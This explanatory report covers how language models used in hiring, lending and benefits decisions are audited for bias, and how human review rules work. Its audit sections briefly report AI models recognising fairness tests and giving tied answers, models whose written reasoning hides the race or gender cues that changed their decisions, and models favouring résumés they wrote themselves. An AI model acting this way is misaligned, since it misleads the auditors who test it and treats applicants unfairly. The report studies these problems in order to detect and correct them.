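Economists developed this method by sending employers fictitious applications that were identical apart from the name. To apply it to the ranker, a tester takes a résumé, removes anything that hints at race or sex, and makes two copies. She gives one copy a name common among white Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. She sends each copy to the model in a separate request, with the vendor's standing instructions and the same job description, and records both scores. She repeats this with hundreds of résumés. She uses dozens of names because names also suggest education and income, and sends each request more than once because a model can answer the same request differently the second time.

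Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such a test on 14 language models. They wrote 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles for real job postings and asked each model whether to advance each candidate to a phone screen. A model shows a preference only when it advances one candidate in a pair and not the other. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. That is a difference of 510 out of 24,024 pairs, so the model advanced white-named candidates 2.12 percentage points more often.

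The tester also has to know how large a gap chance would produce. The highest and lowest of six scores are usually further apart than two scores are, even when the scores differ only by chance. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, report that they overlooked this in an earlier draft. They found that the spread between the highest- and lowest-scoring of six groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same request, and they took this for substantial bias. With six groups and no bias, the ratio would be about 2.25. The remedy is to compare the spread across six groups with the spread across six repeat runs.

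A test may find no gap because it is too weak to detect one. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked their test by adding disparities of known size to some of the results. The test measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably tell gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

### The outcome test

Suppose the employer's 1,000 applicants are 500 men and 500 women, and this time it advances the top 170 instead of the top 100. The employer knows each applicant's sex from a separate form that the ranker never receives. If 100 men and 70 women advance, the rates are 20% for men and 14% for women, so the women's rate is 0.70 times the men's.

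US employers usually compare that ratio with the four-fifths guideline, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The ranker would have needed to advance 80 women to meet that threshold, and it advanced fewer. The guideline comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its interpretive parts, though employers could still calculate the ratio without the guideline. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the agency projected final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

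Luck could also explain a gap. Even if men and women had the same 17% chance of advancing (170 out of 1,000), their rates would usually differ somewhat in any batch of applicants. The standard error of that difference is √(0.17 × 0.83 × (1/500 + 1/500)), or about 0.024. The observed difference of 0.06 is about 2.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large, in either direction, only a little more than 1% of the time.

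An employer needs both calculations. If 10 of 50 men and 7 of 50 women advanced, the ratio would again be 0.70, but the gap would be only 0.8 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. If a very large employer advanced 20% of 50,000 men and 19% of 50,000 women, the ratio would be 0.95 and the gap about four standard errors, so the disparity would be small but almost certainly not due to chance.

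The ratio also depends on whether it compares successes or failures. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that US lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for conventional home-purchase loans in 2023. Lenders refused Black applicants nearly three times as often, but 83.4% of Black applicants and 94.2% of white applicants were not refused, a ratio of 0.89, which satisfies the four-fifths guideline.

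### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose the ranker deducts so much for a career gap that nobody with one advances. Fifty of the 500 men have a gap, as do 185 of the 500 women. Of the remaining 450 men and 315 women, two in nine of each group advance, which gives 100 men and 70 women. Changing the name on a résumé doesn't affect the result, because the ranker treats men and women with gaps alike. The paired test therefore shows no bias, although the outcome test gives a ratio of 0.70.

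An outcome test can also miss discrimination. Suppose the ranker takes two points off every résumé with a woman's name, but the women who applied for this job have more experience than the men. The deduction reduces the number of women who clear the cut-off score from 120 to 100, the same as the number of men. The outcome test gives a perfect 1.00 and doesn't show that 20 women lost their places, whereas a paired test would find the deduction.

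An outcome test measures the whole process, including the cut-off, the recruiter's choices and the mix of people who applied, so a bad ratio doesn't prove that the model is at fault. The employer can check whether the deduction for gaps is the cause by rescoring the same applicants without it and seeing whether the ratio recovers.

### Audits from 2026 and 2025

Nearly all the published experiments are paired tests, since researchers seldom have access to an employer's real applicants.

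The widest gaps in recent audits are in mortgage lending. Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 real applications that US lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each application to a model twice, once with the neighbourhood's true relative income and minority share, and once with the figures for a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models tested refused the first version significantly more often. The gap was widest for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, which refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York but 34.0% of the same applications with the mostly white neighbourhoods' figures.

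The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons, a difference that a lender comparing only approval rates would have missed. Among New York applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods that it refused in both versions, it cited "other" for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered copies. An applicant given "other" as the reason has nothing specific to dispute, such as a wrong debt figure. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods in several states, although the prompt contained no credit information.

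These results probably exaggerate what a lender would see. The four models are small and fairly old, and the prompts left out credit scores and stated the neighbourhood's minority percentage, which a lender could easily omit. An address might still convey some of the same information.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' salary estimates vary with an applicant's gender and race. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five mostly older models estimate a salary for each version. All five gave the male versions higher estimates, by an average of 0.98% to 2.82%. But the versions also differed in their adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and identical adjectives, the name, title and pronouns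 still raised men's estimates in three of four models when the models were prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they were prompted to act as a senior expert. Where the researchers could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gender gap in estimates.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. They made 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates overall, and the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, within the margin of error. Being first on the list helped candidates at least as much as belonging to any group. The study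 is the best evidence that current models treat names alike in hiring, although it used only 12 base profiles per field, and the rankings in lending were less precise.

In the 14-model study, every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Of the 12 later models that Gao and colleagues tested for gender, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Morla and colleagues also found that white men's names scored lowest wherever a hiring effect held up, but the effect was smaller than the variation between responses to identical requests.

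There is much less evidence on tenant screening and public benefits. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models divided $10,000 among several people, the reason for the need affected the amounts far more than race or gender did. People who blamed a voluntary choice, such as leaving a job, received $691 more on average than people who blamed something more stigmatised, such as drinking. A benefits agency whose rules disregard the cause of hardship would have to check that the cause doesn't affect its model's decisions. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) compared models' answers to 100 questions about benefit eligibility across groups of users, which tests the advice a claimant gets, not the decision on her claim. For housing, *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented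 Tabular Prediction* (2026) used real case notes from street outreach workers to predict who would be placed in a home. Testers can use real records to check whether a model's mistakes affect one group more than others, which they cannot establish by swapping names.

Models used in hiring can favor résumés they wrote themselves, a bias that involves no protected group. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common, had several models rewrite them, and asked the models to choose between versions. Most of the models strongly preferred their own text to the human version, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified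 people who had written their own résumés. A name-swap test can't detect this bias because both copies of the résumé have the same author.

The earliest mortgage audit of this kind was by Bowen and colleagues in 2024. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Bowen's team built 6,000 applications from 1,000 real records, stated each applicant's race in the prompt, and found racial disparities in GPT-4 Turbo's underwriting decisions.

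### The comparison with human decision-makers

A model with a 2-point gap may be no more biased than the people it replaces. Gao and colleagues modelled their test on a field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies. According to Keita and colleagues, distinctively Black names reduced the rate at which employers contacted applicants by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues cite 1.6 points, which compares applications within the same employer. By either figure, GPT-3.5-turbo was about as biased as the employers or slightly more so, and the later models didn't share the employers' preference for white names.

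*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) cites an experiment in Toronto in which human landlords did worse, with Black applicants receiving positive replies nearly 12 percentage points less often than white applicants. A fair comparison would require giving a model the same enquiries that the landlords received. The paper also reports that landlords and housing companies already use language models to screen tenants' messages and summarise applications.

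In lending, the models don't seem to be copying people. Real lenders cite insufficient collateral less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants, but the models in the mortgage audit cited it more often for minority neighbourhoods. Lenders and models both gave "other" as a reason more often for these groups. Agarwal and colleagues call the comparison only suggestive, because the lenders' figures concern the applicant's own race and the audit's figures concern the neighbourhood.

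### Why studies disagree about who benefits

The age of the model explains part of the disagreement. GPT-3.5-turbo was the only 2023 model in its study and the only one that significantly favoured white and male names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers have since changed the later stage of training that shapes a model's answers. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and results from one model are weak evidence about other models of its generation.

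Results also depend on the task. Lukk cites earlier work by Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when choosing among candidates but assigned them lower salaries when assessing candidates one at a time. A salary estimate is partly a prediction about a labour market in which women earn less, so a model could favour women for interviews and still predict lower pay for them. This could explain why men had the advantage in Keita and colleagues' salary estimates while women had it in phone-screen decisions.

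In Lukk's experiment, models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly higher than white ones when they assessed requests one at a time, but ranked Asian claimants slightly lower when they compared requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and did not find it, so the format of the question can't be the only factor.

Some tests are also too easy to recognize as tests. When Lukk showed models several appeals that differed only in the names, nearly all the models split the money equally. When the appeals also differed in their stories, the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what such comparisons were for, and 89% of the answers described a fairness or bias test. But the models also gave equal ranks to applicants who differed only in a hobby, so they may produce ties just because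 the files are so similar. Either way, testers should mix applicants of different quality if they want to learn anything from a ranking.

Models can show bias in realistic prompts that they don't show in simple ones. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models to screen résumés under instructions not to discriminate. In simple prompts, the racial gap was close to zero. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates, and Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11. The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones, and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from the company's description made little difference. Asking for reasoning before the answer eliminated the gap,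 but it returned when the researchers added that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview.

### Whether the fixes hold up

The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2023 with 70 written scenarios, including hiring and credit decisions, in which they varied the person's race, gender and age. Claude 2.0 tended to favour women and minorities, and instructions to disregard those traits greatly reduced the effect. Karvonen and Marks tested one of those instructions and three others, but none of the four prevented the gaps that appeared with realistic prompts.

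In the mortgage audit, too, instructions meant to prevent discrimination sometimes widened the gap in refusals. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. A reminder of the law against credit discrimination raised Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 4.1 to 6.8. The same reminder also made the models' reasons vaguer. Agarwal and colleagues made 60 comparisons, one for each combination of model, state and minority group. In 20 of them without the reminder and 35 with it, the model gave "other" as its reason significantly more often for the minority neighbourhood. The researchers did not use the prompt format on which most of these models had been trained, which may have weakened the instructions.

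Reading the model's explanation does not help much in detecting bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Editing the model's internal calculations worked better. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found the direction in which those numbers differ, on average, between Black and white candidates. Suppose the average position along that direction is 4 for one group and 2 for the other. The edit moves every candidate to 3 and leaves the rest of the calculation alone. Across the open-weight models they tried, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also worked when only a college affiliation hinted at race. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test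 by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

This fix requires changing the model's internals, so only the developer or a vendor running an open-weight model can use it. The researchers tested it only for Black and white candidates and for men and women. It also cannot be expected to remove a disparate impact like the one from career gaps, because the model would still mark applicants down for gaps even if it could no longer detect their sex.

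Xu and colleagues used simpler measures to reduce models' preference for their own writing. They told models to ignore who had written a résumé, or combined the models' votes with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own text. Across the models, these measures reduced the bias against human-written résumés by 17% to 63%.

### Which tests fall to the developer and which to the deployer

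A developer can run paired tests before release, and only the developer can do so for every customer at once. It can vary names, pronouns, colleges and neighbourhoods, ask for ratings, rankings and salaries, add realistic company details, and compare the model's reasons as well as its decisions. It can also test for self-preference, and only the developer of a closed model can try editing the model's internals. But the developer has to guess which prompts its customers will use. If it finds no bias when it tests a bare request to score a résumé, a vendor whose instructions add a company description and a top-10% rule learns little about its own product.

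The vendor should therefore repeat the paired test with its actual instructions. Testing five hundred résumés under two names, with three runs each, takes 3,000 requests, which is inexpensive. Morla and colleagues put the cost of their whole benchmark at under ten dollars per model. The vendor also needs to repeat the test whenever the model changes, which may happen without notice. Lukk used dated model versions where possible because providers regularly update the model behind an unchanged name.

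Only the deployer can run the full outcome test, because it alone has the real applicants, the cut-off and the final decisions. It can do this before the product goes live by having the ranker score last year's applications, applying the planned cut-off and calculating the ratio, provided it knows the applicants' groups. A small employer will often have too few applicants to learn much, as the example with 50 men and 50 women showed. A vendor with many such customers could pool their counts for similar jobs, but only if its contracts require them to report who advanced.

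## Setting a human review requirement

An employer can use an outcome test to find that its ranker lets too few women through, but the test doesn't help an individual applicant whose score is wrong. Developers mostly rely on a human reviewer to catch that mistake, but OpenAI doesn't define "human review" and Google doesn't define "human supervision". Anthropic asks that, before a result takes effect, it be meaningfully reviewed by a qualified person with authority to change it. It also asks for disclosure to the person affected.

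### Anthropic's elements, one by one

Under Anthropic's policy, a qualified person needs a licence only if the law requires one for the work, so a recruiter can generally qualify on training or experience alone. This requires knowledge of hiring but not of how models go wrong, and a recruiter with 20 years in the job may not know that a model can favour model-written résumés. Experience also doesn't guarantee independent judgement. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) cites research suggesting that even experienced recruiters who say they are sceptical of AI may accept its inconsistent recommendations.

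Anthropic's policy requires the reviewer to "meaningfully review" the recommendation but doesn't say what that involves. It sets no minimum time and doesn't require the reviewer to open the résumé, although "meaningfully" must at least rule out approving every recommendation with one click.

The reviewer must also have authority to change the recommendation. Most recruiters have this authority on paper, but whether they use it depends on how hard it is to disagree. If a caseworker can accept a recommendation with one click but needs a written justification and a manager's signature to depart from it, she will rarely do so. EDPS (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists among common mistaken assumptions the belief that human operators "possess the authority to decide". It also lists the assumption that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises the system. Readers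 could easily take Google's wording to mean this.

Anthropic requires the review before the customer uses the recommendation "to implement a decision", so a tool that ranks job applicants can't send rejections overnight for a recruiter to check in the morning. The OpenAI and Google texts don't specify timing, so a property manager could argue that a monthly check of refusals is enough, even though the landlord has let the flat to someone else by then.

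Disclosure is the least demanding of the requirements. The customer must tell the applicant that AI was used, but doesn't have to say which facts counted against her, who reviewed them or how to object. Anthropic doesn't specify when the customer must tell her, so a sentence on the application form might be enough.

### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting "without any human intervention". The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation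 must still let the person obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the result. She is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved, which is much more than Anthropic requires its customers to tell her.

The EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* made it harder to use a human signature to take a decision outside the rule on "solely" automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

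The German court that referred the case saw that if only the lender made the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the CJEU noted that a poor score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the agency that calculates the score and not just on the lender.

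The résumé ranker has the same structure. If the recruiter opens only the top 100 of 1,000 résumés, the employer draws entirely on the score to reject the other 900. If she reads all 1,000 and often departs from the ranking, the score probably isn't the decision. A vendor in Europe therefore can't settle its own legal position by making customers promise to review, because the answer depends on how they actually use the scores. The ruling is less clear when two companies help produce the score. SCHUFA held the data and designed the method, whereas the ranker's vendor writes the instructions and the developer's model produces the score. The vendor looks more like SCHUFA, but the court did not have to consider a developer.

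### California's definition of human involvement

California's privacy rules come closer to a checklist. They apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, and the California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* confirms that this includes technology that uses AI. Mondaq's *Automated Decision Making Under the Microscope* reported that the rules were expected to take effect from 1 January 2026. A business falls outside the rules if a human is involved. According to National Law Review, a legal news site, that person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

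The duty to look at other information is the most useful part, and Anthropic's text has no equivalent. A recruiter who reads only the ranker's score and its two-sentence explanation has reviewed the recommendation without looking at anything that could contradict it. In California she would also have to open the résumé. A developer could copy California's condition almost word for word.

Earlier drafts covered more systems. A 2023 version included any system that facilitated human decisions "in whole or in part". The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) still included technology that substantially facilitated them. National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* explains that this meant being a "key factor" in the person's decision. A tool that ranks applicants would often be a key factor even for a conscientious recruiter. Under the final rules, that recruiter's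 involvement exempts the employer entirely.

That gives employers a reason to describe their process as human. According to a second National Law Review article, the duties are burdensome, and the work of avoiding them will probably fall on fairly senior staff. But if the senior person defers to the score, the applicant loses the protections that apply to automated decisions without getting an independent judgment. Anthropic's structure is better on this point because its disclosure duty applies no matter how good the review is.

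### Whether reviewers correct the model

All these rules assume that a person who can disagree with a model will do so when the model is wrong. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study of 528 people recruited online. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five men's résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified, with work histories matched for quality; two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants completed one round without help, then three with recommendations from a simulated AI whose bias the researchers controlled. The analysis covered 1,526 of these rounds.

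Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the AI recommended only white candidates for high-status jobs, participants chose a white majority 90% of the time, and when it recommended only non-white candidates, they chose a non-white majority 91% of the time. The researchers also tested moderate bias, modelled on the behaviour of real systems, and participants reproduced it almost fully. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured white candidates in about 74% of cases and participants did so in 75%. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor followed them to a considerable extent.

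The participants in that study weren't professional recruiters and had no real vacancy to fill. But Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a separate experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. These professionals were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair (European Commission, 2025). Changing the AI had more effect than adding a human reviewer, since the fair version reduced gender bias in the final decisions.

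Evidence from a real recruitment platform is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared candidate lists that recruiters compiled by searching a CV database with lists from automated matching and lists that combined the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the purely automated ones, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. Recruiters who search a database have to judge candidates themselves, whereas Wilson's participants read the résumés with recommendations already beside them. This may explain much of the difference, though neither study varied the order in which people saw the résumé and the recommendation.

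*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the most thorough case against relying on human review. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals and found that those calling for "meaningful" oversight never defined it. They tended to specify that reviewers should be able to override the algorithm, understand it and weigh other information. Green found little evidence that any of these requirements works. American judges did override risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release, and they were harsher when the defendant was Black. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong answers more. People still deferred to automated advice after being trained and explicitly told to check it.

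Green also objects on political grounds that a review requirement reassures the public that a faulty system is safe, and that when the system fails, the blame falls on a caseworker who chose neither the software nor her workload. Anthropic's policy is open to this criticism, since it makes the qualified person "responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the outcome without requiring her employer to give her time for the review. Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm publicly before adopting it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to drop any tool they trust only because people will override it.

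Much of this research concerns predictions that nobody can check when the decision is made, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. But it also notes that child welfare experts have corrected wrong advice and that chatbot users readily spot factual errors. Reviewers seem to do better when they have something to check the output against.

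The evidence that bias training reduces deference to the AI is weak. Wilson and colleagues had some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. Those participants chose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and the shift could reflect a change in people's own preferences rather than greater resistance to the AI. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. The better-supported remedies are a less biased model and more time for the reviewer.

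### What it costs to read 1,000 files

If a recruiter paid $40 an hour spends six minutes on each of 1,000 applications, the review takes 100 hours and costs $4,000 per vacancy. At thirty seconds each, it takes a little over eight hours and costs about $333. Wilson's participants had roughly a minute for each qualified résumé, twice as long as in the quicker review, and they mostly reproduced the AI's preferences. The researchers chose that pace to match real screening.

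An employer could vary the review time, giving six minutes to each of the 200 applicants nearest the cut-off and one minute to each of the other 800, for a total of about 33 hours. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied lending decisions, supports concentrating on difficult files because it found human judgment most valuable in ambiguous cases. But the score determines which files look ambiguous. If the model overlooks a nursing licence, the applicant may score 20 out of 100 and be far from the cut-off.

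Reading the full files of a random sample of low scorers guards against this. If the model has badly misjudged 5% of the low scorers, a sample of 60 files, which takes six hours to read, has about a 95% chance of containing at least one such mistake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). An employer who finds one would then have to go back to the rest. Applicants outside the sample still don't get a review, so sampling can supplement a duty to review each recommendation but can't satisfy it.

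The order of work matters too. A reviewer could read the résumé and record a provisional view before she sees the model's score. Comparing the two would then make any disagreement visible, though she would save no reading time.

### Records that show whether review happened

A deployer that wants to prove its review is real will probably start with the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change. Green notes that some official guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that the decision is in fact automated, and a rate of zero across 1,000 files should certainly cause concern. A rate above zero shows very little by itself about how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose the model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 applicants, and two reviewers each change 50 recommendations, an override rate of 5%. One corrects 40 errors and wrongly changes 10 good recommendations. The other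 chooses which 50 to change at random, which on average corrects two or three errors and spoils 47 or 48 good recommendations.

When a reviewer changes a model's recommendation, the deployer needs to record whether the change helped or hurt the applicant, the reason for it, and, for a sample of changes, whether a second person agreed. The deployer should also break the changes down by protected group where it lawfully can, because reviewers who overturn rejections of men more often than rejections of women would add a bias that the model didn't have.

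The time a reviewer spends on each file is easy to log, but long times can be misleading because a résumé left open during lunch counts as an hour of review. Very short times are more informative, since nobody can compare a three-page résumé with a job description in eight seconds. The log should show whether the reviewer opened the underlying document as well as how long the score was on the screen.

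Seeded errors come closest to measuring whether a reviewer catches the model's mistakes, which is the purpose of the rule. The deployer mixes in fictitious applications for which it knows the model's recommendation is wrong, and counts how many the reviewer catches. If she catches 12 of 20, her rate is 60%, but with so few seeds the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. Wilson's study used an unqualified fifth candidate as a similar check on attention. Participants chose him in 345 of 2,300 rounds, or 15%, although the AI never recommended him. A seeded error should be harder to spot than that, and the model should recommend the wrong decision, because the test is meant to measure whether the reviewer can resist a wrong recommendation.

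A developer drafting a review clause could reasonably require seeded errors and a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch them, which would let both sides check whether the review is "meaningful". Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeded errors, though, and seeding doesn't replace paired and outcome tests.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The best-documented failure of unreviewed decisions in public benefits or elsewhere is MiDAS, a system Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced around 2013. It used logic trees, not a language model, and found fraud when a claimant failed to return a questionnaire or gave certain multiple-choice answers, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described software that searched for discrepancies in claimants' records, decided automatically whether they had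 committed fraud, and then began collecting the money by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. The Associated Press (2017) reported that penalties could reach 400%.

The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and later re-examined them. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) gives the results for 62,784 cases that nobody had appealed. The computer alone had resolved 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those fraud findings. An earlier review of about 22,000 computer-only cases had put the error rate at 93%. The state began refunding more than $20.8 million. It later agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action over property it had seized without due process (State of Michigan, 2022). About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

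The computer started the other 22,589 cases and then passed them to an investigator, and the agency still reversed 44% of them. These cases are more useful to anyone drafting a review clause, because they show that nearly half the findings can be wrong even when a person is involved. The drop from 85% to 44% doesn't measure the benefit of a human reviewer, since the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

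The reason seems to be partly the information the investigators had. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a State of Michigan progress report on these cases, the agency linked 72% of the reversals to its averaging of quarterly wages. Suppose a woman earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaged over the quarter, her wages come to about $460 a week, so she appears to have been working while she claimed. An investigator who sees only the average will confirm the fraud finding, even though asking the employer for weekly payroll records would clear her. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also reported that, because of a fault in importing data, the system often accused people without all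 the relevant information. California's condition that the reviewer consider other relevant information addresses this problem directly, while a rule requiring only a qualified person with authority does not.

The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to defraud anyone. A computer can calculate an overpayment from the right records, but deciding whether someone meant to cheat requires a judgment about that person. An unreturned questionnaire is poor evidence of intent.

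Anthropic's policy would require review of a recommendation to stop someone's benefits, so it appears to cover a modern system like MiDAS. But the policy exempts fixed rules, and treating a missing questionnaire as fraud is a fixed rule. An agency could have Claude check whether the questionnaire arrived, apply the rule, and argue that no review was necessary. A drafter could close this gap by denying the exemption to any rule that ends in a penalty or an accusation.

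### Approving some people and sending the rest to a reviewer

Michigan's experience supports reviewing adverse decisions. The best argument for Anthropic's waiver of human review for favourable benefits decisions is the time that review takes. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims and has two caseworkers, who each spend 30 hours a week on reviews and take six minutes per claim. Reviewing every claim takes nearly 17 weeks. If the model grants 7,000 claims immediately, reviewing the other 3,000 takes five weeks, so even claimants whose cases are reviewed get an answer sooner.

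That advantage depends on the agency keeping its caseworkers, and claimants still have to pay rent while they wait for review. A state audit reported by Michigan Capitol Confidential found that, in December 2022, the unemployment agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of about 800,000 open fraud investigations. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) described how issues flagged by MiDAS delayed or invalidated claims, and quoted a claimant whose landlord "just had to deal with it". A claimant waiting for review has received no adverse decision, so a policy that regulates only decisions may treat her as unharmed.

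Automatic approval can also affect how caseworkers review the remaining claims. A caseworker knows that the model did not approve any of the files in her queue. Given how closely people follow recommendations, she may read that as advice to refuse. An agency could test for this by immediately paying 300 claimants the model approved and placing unmarked copies of their files in the queue, which would take 30 hours to review. If reviewers refuse many of the copies, either the model is too generous or reviewers are suspicious of honest claims because they are in the queue. A caseworker who does not work on the queue can read the refused files to find out which.

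A developer could limit the waiting more directly by attaching two conditions to the waiver. The agency would have to record waiting times for each group of claimants, and if a person had not decided a claim by a set deadline, it would have to pay provisionally until one did. The agency would then bear some of the cost of a slow review, which now falls almost entirely on the claimant.

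## Carrying the rule to vendors, clouds, governments and open-weight users

A benefits agency has to meet conditions like these only if it has agreed to them, and the developer may have no contract with the agency. The agency might buy its software from a contractor that accesses the model through a cloud company. The developer's rule then has to pass through two or three contracts, and the people who drafted the later ones may never have read it.

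### From the developer to the employer

A developer can reach the employer that uses the résumé ranker through a flow-down term, which requires the vendor to impose the same rule on its own customers.

OpenAI and Anthropic hold the vendor responsible for its customers but don't tell it what to put in its contracts with them. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement makes the vendor responsible for everyone who uses its application and requires it not to let them violate OpenAI's policies. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow the vendor "and its Users" to use Claude only in compliance with the usage policy. A vendor could write the rule into its contract with the employer, build the ranker so that a recruiter can't reject anyone without opening the résumé, or do neither and accept the risk.

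Anthropic has become stricter. In earlier terms, it asked vendors for "reasonable efforts" to make their users comply, so a vendor that put the rule in its contracts and sent an annual reminder had probably done enough, even if an employer ignored it. The current terms drop that qualification, so a vendor now appears to be in breach whenever an employer skips the review, though the vendor still won't find out unless the employer tells it.

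The commercial terms require the vendor to give its customers one warning, that factual statements in the model's output may be false and need checking. They don't require the vendor to tell customers that a qualified person must review each recommendation. Anthropic addresses its usage policy to the end users of products that contain Claude, so the employer nominally has duties under a document it may never have seen. A contract ordinarily binds only those who agreed to it, so Anthropic is left to pursue the vendor rather than the employer.

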